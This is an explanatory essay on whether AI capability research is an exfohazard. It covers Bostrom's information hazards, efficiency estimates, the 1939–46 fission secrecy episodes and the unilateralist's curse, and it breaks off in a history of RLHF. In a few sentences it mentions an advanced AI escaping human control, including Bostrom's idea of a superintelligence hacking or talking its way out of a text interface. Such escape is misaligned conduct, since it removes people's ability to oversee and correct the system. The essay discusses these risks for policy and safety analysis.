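# Exfohazards in AI: knowledge that would make a rogue AI easier to build

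## Exfohazards and rogue AI: the argument

An exfohazard is true information that endangers society if it spreads, though it does not harm the person who knows it and may well be useful to them. Instructions for building a nuclear weapon cheaply would be an example. Some people who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence think some of their own field's knowledge is exfohazardous, because a method that makes advanced AI cheaper or easier to build also makes it easier to build a rogue AI, meaning an advanced system that acts outside human control, whether through its builders' carelessness or by their intent. If they are right, a researcher who finds such a method has a reason to keep it secret. But AI safety researchers learn from published work and rely on others to find their mistakes.

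The worry is older than the field of AI, though the terms for it are recent. Physicists faced a similar choice over nuclear fission in 1939.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excluded falsehoods, though they can also do harm. The definition requires only a risk, so a paper on a dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if no one ever misuses it. The harm also doesn't have to outweigh the good, so a tip that leads the police to a fugitive is an information hazard from the fugitive's point of view.

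Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information is conveyed, and three of these forms matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The AI counterpart would be a full recipe for training one of the most capable models: the code, the make-up of the training data, the settings and the order of the steps, in enough detail for a competent team to follow without having to discover anything.

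An idea hazard can cause harm without such detail. Bostrom observed that just the idea of a fission bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and that a demonstration alone can help others by showing them that the thing can be done. When a company announces a model with an ability that no earlier model had, its rivals learn that the ability is achievable. Even if they don't learn how the company achieved it, they can move people and money to the problem with much less fear of a dead end.

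An attention hazard can arise even when every idea is already in print. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a long list of options to search, and anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search. In AI, the list consists of published suggestions for better training, most of which help little. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) says in an interview which of these suggestions the company uses. The engineer has saved listeners months of testing without disclosing a new idea. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention to information. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

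Bostrom also used the term "artificial intelligence hazard" for the danger that comes from a program's cleverness rather than from any machinery it starts out with. He thought that a superintelligence confined to a text interface might hack or talk its way out. Research that leads towards such a program is an example of what he called a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people new capabilities that do harm whether or not any particular enemy exists to exploit them. People who argue for withholding AI research treat it as a development hazard. Bostrom added that a development can carry such a hazard and still deserve vigorous pursuit.

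### The word "exfohazard"

Bostrom's definition covers both the spoiler that ruins a novel for one reader and the genome of smallpox. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wanted different words for them. He thought "infohazard", the usual short form, had picked up mystical overtones from people who used it for knowledge that injures whoever learns it. He proposed keeping the word for that strange case, in which a person would ask not to be told, and finding another for what he called "collectively destructive" information, which helps the average hearer but does net damage once many people have it. His example was a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials, which any one person might be glad to know, if only to sell it, but which society as a whole would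 rather nobody knew.

Yudkowsky first leaned towards "sociohazard". He preferred a reader's suggestion, "outfohazard", but his mind kept turning it into "exfohazard", so he settled on that.

Other readers objected that Bostrom's word already covered both cases. They pointed out that people in biosecurity were using "infohazard" in the broad sense, and that the dangerous technological secret was the more common and more important meaning, so any new name should go to knowledge that harms its knower. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, agrees, writing in its explainer on Bostrom's term that harm to the knower is only a subset of information hazards and that restricting the word to it is a misuse. The objectors are plainly right about the word's history. Yudkowsky's distinction is still useful, because the two kinds of information call for opposite behaviour.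 Someone who dreads a spoiler can stop reading, but a person who holds collectively destructive information has every private reason to want it, and often to pass it on.

Some of the objectors worried that a word for "information that ought to stay hidden" would help people who have something to hide. An organisation could call its own misconduct an infohazard. Any company that keeps a method secret on grounds of safety is open to the same suspicion when the secret is also worth money.

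The new word "exfohazard" caught on mainly among alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. One participant in the online discussion *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* defined it as information that should not be leaked. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because almost any finding about AI might help somebody build something. Convergence Analysis recommends the weaker label "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way the harm would happen, and warns against applying the stronger label to a whole science.

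### The argument in five premises

Liu and Writer put the case briefly in a video script for the channel Rational Animations. They begin with fentanyl. In the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler way to synthesise the drug, illegal laboratories took it up and produced far more, and this contributed to the present wave of overdose deaths. Knowledge that makes a rogue AI easier to build is an exfohazard for the same reason, they argue, since it raises the chance that such a system appears, and causes human extinction, before anyone has worked out how to align it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

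1. An advanced AI outside human control could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. Technical knowledge lowers the cost of building advanced AI.
3. As the cost falls, more people can build it, and some of them will be careless or malicious.
4. Making such a system controllable is harder than making it capable, and will take longer.
5. Nobody can recall knowledge after publication.

Publishing this kind of knowledge while we still don't know how to control AI therefore raises the risk for everyone, even if each reader benefits from it.

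Hardly anyone disputes that published knowledge cannot be withdrawn. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose their power to restrain AI, rates continued progress in algorithms as "almost impossible" to reverse. Critics question whether withholding a method changes much, since secrecy achieves only a six-month delay if another laboratory finds the same method six months later.

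The claim about falling costs and more builders sounds obvious, yet its consequences are open to argument. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set it out as a small model. An investment *i* buys an amount of computation *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on hardware prices, and the state of algorithms, *f*ₐ, determines how much performance *p* the computation yields:

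*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve with time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders reach each dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. Pilz and colleagues find this delay somewhat reassuring because the leaders can use it to build defences, for instance by using a strong model to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. They expect this to help less in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

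The interval does not help if the leader's own system escapes control. In that case the first rogue AI comes from a rich company with excellent engineers, and publishing does harm mainly by speeding up everybody, including that company, and less by letting in newcomers. People who make the exfohazard argument do not always say which of these dangers they mean, though the remedies differ. A secret shared among a few leading companies would keep out newcomers but do nothing about the danger from the leaders.

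People disagree much more deeply about whether an uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic. Bostrom thought that an AI whose general reasoning surpassed that of humans would bring an existential risk, but also that a program would have to be very advanced to pose any significant threat through its own ingenuity. Barnett also counts weaker systems as dangerous if they can speed up the development of stronger ones, or if someone could modify them to do harm. Someone who rejects the premise altogether can still fear that criminals will use AI, but that is a different argument with different remedies.

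I would tentatively say that the claimed relation between control and capability is only a judgement, and most of the argument's urgency depends on it.

Nobody has a measure of progress in control comparable to the measures of capability. If reliable control came first, a careless builder could simply use it, and publishing a cheaper training method would do far less harm, though a malicious builder would still leave the control out. What people publish also changes the gap between capability and control. This is why people usually distinguish alignment research from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more or cheaper to build. It is also why some propose judging a publication by its differential effect, meaning how much it speeds up safety work compared with capabilities work.

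### How far knowledge lowers the barrier

Researchers have numbers for only one of the premises, that knowledge lowers the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names computation, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it rises as methods improve.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting text in standard collections. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula in which a model's error *L* falls as it gets more parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training data *D*:

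*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that the contribution of each parameter and each piece of data grows exponentially over the years, and fitted the two growth rates to the record. Because training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, the two rates add up to one rate for computation. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

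If the cost of a training run halves every 8 months, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million after four years and six halvings, hardware prices aside. At the ends of the interval, it would cost from one or two hundred thousand dollars to about $9 million. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, a much smaller task, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in chips instead. At 3× a year, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later.

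The historical rate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later estimates fall into two groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of using models of a given ability, which fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then restricts the comparison to open models and divides out the effect of cheaper hardware, which leaves about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22× for a similar measure, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

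Other analysts get much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and reports yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median near 10×, but describes its method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less training computation than any before them, and draws a line through them for each level. The median line falls 16× a year and a weighted average 60×. For the following year, MIRI expects about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Anson Ho has also revised his view upwards. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10× a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and adds that his guess might change from day to day.

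A low estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed past progress from experiments on individual innovations and found a rate of about 2.1× a year for the period that Ho and colleagues had studied.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | $100 million run after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, at the scale of leading models | 2.1× | $5.1 million |
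| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | $1.6 million |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices for using open models | 3× | $1.2 million |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | 10× | $10,000 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | $1,500 to $8 |

The last column applies each yearly rate four times, and the results at the bottom of the table are not believable. Rates that high may describe a year or two in which many developers catch up with a level that others have already reached, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. The data are also thin. Ho concedes that his 2024 paper falsely treated all laboratories as equally good at any given date, and that by one critic's estimate the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. "Several times a year" is about as much as the evidence supports.

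Who benefits matters more to the argument. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations and found that most of the changes each saved less than half the computation. The large gains came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data. Both gains grow with scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, compared with 10^26 for the largest runs, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. On this account, someone with a few chips gains little from knowledge that is very valuable to a frontier developer. However, the experiments used very small models, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach the scale that matters.

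Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, greater computation explained 80–90% of performance, so which companies led depended mostly on money and chips. Below the frontier, however, the computation needed to reach one modest score on a broad test of knowledge fell 50-fold among major developers, and close to 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Techniques shared across the field made everyone about 7.5 times more efficient, and techniques specific to single companies contributed about as much to the small, efficient models. This suggests that companies keep some of their advantage to themselves, although "technique" here also includes good engineering and good data.

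Better data may account for more of the progress in AI than better model design. In a small-scale experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared advances in model design since 2019 with advances in collecting and filtering training text, and the text appeared to matter more. They warn against reading the result naively. If it holds up, a published paper on model design gives away less than the exfohazard argument assumes, and a cleaned dataset, or the know-how for making one, gives away more.

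So knowledge quickly lowers the barrier to abilities that somebody has already achieved. The evidence that it lets small or poorly funded groups reach the frontier is much weaker.

### Knowledge, weights and chips

Someone trying to build a rogue AI needs data, engineers and computers as well as knowledge. Knowledge is easier to spread than the rest, because a method can be described in a paper or a conversation, and employees who know it take it with them when they leave. The same method can also be used to build later models.

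Weights are the trained parameters of a finished model, and whoever has them can skip the training. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run. Anyone can download and modify the weights of the leading open-weight models, which Barnett puts at about one terabyte, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Pilz and colleagues therefore call the release of weights irreversible. In Bostrom's terms, weights are an extreme data hazard, a finished product rather than a blueprint, though they do not by themselves show how to train a better model.

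A developer can also lose some of its advantage without revealing its methods or weights. In distillation, someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. A company that keeps its research secret but sells access to its model still lets others benefit from some of that research.

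Chips are physical objects that can't be copied over the internet. A handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Barnett therefore considers chips the natural place for governments to exert control, and thinks smuggled or scattered chips would be difficult to deal with but not nearly hopeless, as knowledge is once it has spread. But knowledge also weakens control over chips, because every gain in efficiency reduces the number a builder needs. Barnett writes that this kind of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

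### The conflict with safety research

The people who would have to solve the control problem need much of the same knowledge. To test whether a safety method works on a frontier model, a researcher must know a lot about how the developer trained it, and to improve on the method, must know what others have tried. Liu and Writer, who argue for caution, also give two examples of the harm secrecy can do. The Soviet government knew of flaws in the design of the Chernobyl reactor. If the operators had known too, they might not have run the risky test that destroyed it. The United States was so secretive about how it made a nuclear weapons material, code-named FOGBANK, that the knowledge was effectively lost. Engineers then spent years discovering that their new process removed an impurity the material required.

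Researchers could share results privately within a trusted group, but one participant in *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that any vetting or security a research community could set up would stop a determined government. The participant thought such a group would end up sharing its secrets only with the most capable and dangerous organisations in the world. Even a secure group would have to decide whom to admit, and Bostrom, who catalogued information hazards, was wary of that power. He wrote that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose standing comes chiefly from their access to secrets.

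Bostrom described two possible responses without choosing between them. Scholars could give up the assumption that all knowledge deserves promotion, and let outsiders, who have less stake in a field, help decide which parts of it to hold back. Or they could keep an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry, arguing that norms of truth-seeking are fragile and that convenient exceptions would weaken them.

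The estimates of algorithmic efficiency are a small example of the conflict. Ho and colleagues published their figure along with their data and code. A critic found a weakness in the statistics that Ho called potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", and Gundlach and colleagues then tested the innovations one by one. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous a published method is needs their correction. But the correction also shows which well-known innovations improved efficiency at scale and which hardly mattered, and that would help a developer with a new cluster of chips.

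## Fission research, 1939 to 1946

In 1939 and again in 1940, a few physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print because they feared that Germany would use them to build a bomb. People who want AI researchers to withhold dangerous methods cite this as proof that scientists can censor themselves. Sceptics also cite it, because the first attempt failed within weeks and historians disagree about what the second achieved.

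### Szilard's request

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus, and the reaction would grow exponentially. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of his efforts, he may have wanted to hide the technology or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

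In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons can split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on the physicists' papers and interviews. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

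On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. Joliot-Curie received no cable, and in March he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

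The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would abide by the majority, and asked the journal to hold the papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to the journals, which would record the date to protect their claim to priority but would not print the papers until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

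Support for the plan came quickly. Two prominent British physicists backed it. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along.

Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard cabled back to explain that this work concerned only a few delayed neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie answered that he favored publishing immediately.

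*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb, attributes the French team's refusal to a single published letter. Weart found several more reasons. The team thought a bomb was many years away and nuclear power much closer, and they needed to publish first to get money for developing nuclear power. They believed in open science. They doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact, or that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as they knew, only two refugees with marginal positions at Columbia were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more plausible to them.

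On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Both countries began official research.

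### Censorship by the journals

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. Physicists in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. A new government committee on uranium, which rarely met, left the matter to them. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design. He also proposed paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they were giving up a chance to become known.

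In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper on neptunium, the first step along the same route, by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had not seen the connection with fission.

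Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, chaired a new subcommittee of the National Research Council. He had already begun writing to journal editors to propose a voluntary scheme in which they would send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would circulate the paper by mail, release it if it was harmless, and otherwise show it only to a limited number of people working in the field. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

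Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, with no government involvement. Breit's task was easier than Szilard's because he needed the agreement of editors in only one country, not laboratories in several. The war also helped. After the French army collapsed, Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

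### Graphite and heavy water

The most famous secret of this period was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The choice was between graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's cross-section, which expresses its tendency to absorb neutrons, as 3.0 millibarns (3.0 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²), low enough to make graphite promising. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side and the figure stayed secret.

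In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did a similar experiment in Heidelberg. They let neutrons spread through a sphere of Siemens graphite, measured how far the neutrons typically got before the graphite absorbed them, and worked out the absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *L* is that distance, *N* the density of atoms and σₛ the cross-section for scattering. The answer was 9.2 millibarns. After subtracting what they took to be the share of impurities, they got 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate 7.8 at most. Bothe advised against graphite, the programme concentrated on heavy water, and it never got enough. Weart concludes that if Fermi's figure had been published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

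Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime results and found that both sides had used a value for σₛ about a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high. With the correct value, Bothe's graphite absorbed 7.7 millibarns, against about 3.2 for pure carbon. The difference came mostly from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Siemens graphite contained the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron, while the American graphites contained 1.4 to 3.4 by the corrected figures. Fermi's figure of 3.0 millibarns was close to the truth, but almost certainly only because his errors cancelled. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

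By April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, had found the boron in the graphite. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers needed all the coke the country had. The Americans had also struggled with impurities. They succeeded after finding an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania, and after the War Production Board took over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer.

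Park and colleagues make a strong case that publishing Fermi's number wouldn't have given Germany a graphite reactor. It might have encouraged the Germans to look for better graphite sooner, but Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939. Secrecy was also incomplete. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, though the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Ord still accepts the older view that a bad measurement misled the Germans.

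Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium gained little time against Germany, where physicists had the same idea by July 1940, two months after he did. British physicists had it in early 1941. Soviet scientists learned of it only in 1943, from spies, but they had overlooked the neptunium paper already in print, so they might have overlooked Turner's too. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) calls Germany's failure to build a bomb weak evidence that secrecy worked, since the Germans could have known something and not believed it, or not passed it on to the right people.

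### Clues left by secrecy

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, looked through recent journals from the United States, Britain and Germany and found no mention of fission. He rightly concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort. In November Stalin questioned four senior scientists about the bomb, and then started a project. The letter may not have been decisive. Soviet intelligence had its own sources, and *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) reports that Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, said only that the letter may have played some role.

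Ord describes an earlier clue, from 1940, when Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from American journals. He doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. Breit's committee could keep a paper's contents secret, but it could not hide that the author had stopped publishing. The silence was an idea hazard because an informed reader could infer from it that other governments thought a bomb worth pursuing. Ord considers the bomb's feasibility one of the most important secrets, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it.

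The Smyth Report shows that editing can also attract attention. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected his scientists to scatter after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public account to show them what they were allowed to discuss. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, mentioned that some fission products absorb so many neutrons that they had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working, an effect known as reactor poisoning. Someone removed that sentence before Princeton University Press published its edition in September.

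In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. It followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence word for word, so someone in the Soviet Union had evidently compared the two editions. Ord writes that the discrepancy alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. The translation proves only that they noticed the sentence. It is harder to say whether the sentence saved their engineers any work, though Soviet spies had already supplied much of the report's contents.

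### Secrecy by law

Congress gave nuclear secrecy a permanent legal basis with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act created a category called "restricted data", covering all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Such data were secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing them would not harm national defence. This applied no matter who produced the data. If a physicist worked out a bomb design alone, without seeing any government documents, the design would have been restricted data from the start, and lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

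The law went much further than Breit's committee, which had judged papers one at a time and hoped to publish them later. It even blocked civilian nuclear power until 1954, when Congress relaxed it to let private companies build power stations. Some current proposals for restricting AI research include similar legal secrecy.

Liu and Writer illustrate the drawbacks of secrecy with FOGBANK, a material that American engineers forgot how to make. The official record supports them only in part. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, GAO found that the agency in charge had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, that almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and that the agency had dismantled the old plant except for a small pilot facility. When the agency needed FOGBANK again to refurbish a submarine warhead, the new plant opened about a year late,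 its final batches had problems, and the first refurbished warhead was also a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

GAO blames the loss on missing records, staff departures and poor management. Secrecy probably made it more likely, because no outside laboratory could have preserved the recipe or pointed out the missing impurity. Even the material's composition was classified, according to a former Oak Ridge manager quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. But good records would also have preserved the recipe, and an agency can keep good records of classified work.

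Even a law with severe penalties did not stop everyone from publishing. By the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the magazine as an example of a general problem. When any one of several people can release something, the person who most overrates the benefit tends to release it, even if all of them care only about the common good.

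Suppose that releasing a result has a true value *V*, negative if release does harm. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with an independent random error, and releases the result if the estimate comes out above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that somebody releases it is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Let *V* be −1, so that release is actually harmful, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone releases the result only if they overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of 16%. The probability that at least one person does so rises to 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten, even if each member is just as careful and well informed as the person acting alone.

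Joliot-Curie's decision fits this pattern in part. Several groups could have published in the spring of 1939, most of the people Szilard approached had agreed to wait, and one team's refusal ended the plan. But the French team also stood to gain from publishing first, and the model leaves out self-interest. The physicists' errors also weren't independent. Bohr, Fermi and the French all thought a bomb unlikely, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare kind of uranium that a practical bomb would need. If everyone makes the same error, the probability of release stays at 16% however many people there are, and consulting colleagues doesn't help. It's also debatable whether publication was harmful on balance, since the French paper prompted both British and German research, and the British results later helped convince the Americans that a bomb was practical.

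Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias. One way is to pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, as Weisskopf's telegram invited the French to do. This approach fails if they still disagree afterwards, or if sharing the evidence is itself dangerous.

Another remedy is for each person to correct privately for the curse, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the estimated value because the highest bidder has probably overestimated. Each potential publisher would estimate the result's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against release. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on one above 1. In the harmful case above, four people who use that threshold release the result about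 9% of the time instead of 50%. The threshold also prevents some beneficial releases. A result with a true value of +1 is released 94% of the time, instead of almost always.

People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by deferring to a law or an institution, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. In the five-person example, majority voting cuts the probability of harmful release from 58% to 3%. Fermi did roughly this at Columbia when he agreed to abide by the majority's decision, though he still thought it was wrong.

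Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that dissidents who ignored the majority have historically done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, on the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. A later essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset an excessive deference to authority that scientists no longer show. Neither side has counted cases, so the historical argument is unresolved.

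### How fission differed from AI

Szilard could try to persuade physicists worldwide by letter to withhold their fission results because so few people were involved. In March 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the decisive experiment, and a year later Breit could control American publication through a handful of editors. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Developers have released hundreds of language models within a few years, and researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval.

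Knowledge was also a small part of what a bomb required. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money, of which scientific work took 8%. The programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak. A uranium bomb used about ten tonnes of natural uranium, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled some 90% of the world's high-grade ore. A country that read every secret paper would still have needed the ore and the factories. Advanced chips are scarce too, but a developer needs fewer of them each year to get the same result.

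Finally, the physicists were hiding their work from an enemy in a war that would end. Fear of Germany persuaded reluctant scientists to cooperate, and from 1942 the American government provided money, guards and a reason to stay silent. Breit could promise authors that their papers would appear later. If an AI researcher withholds a method until someone has learned to control advanced AI, no one can tell them when they will be able to publish it.

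## Learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method to come out of alignment research, and it has made a great deal of money. People compare an AI system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers who worried about uncontrolled AI developed the method and published their work at each stage, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. Some of the researchers' colleagues think this brought dangerous AI closer.

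### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to get more reward. This works well for a game with a score. But nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a robot for scrambling an egg, and a crude formula may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had the system learn the score from people instead.

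Three things happened at once in their set-up. The system acted in a game or a simulation. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to every moment of a clip, according to the formula

*P*(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

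where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the person should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The system then trained on the reward model's scores, as if they were the score of a game.

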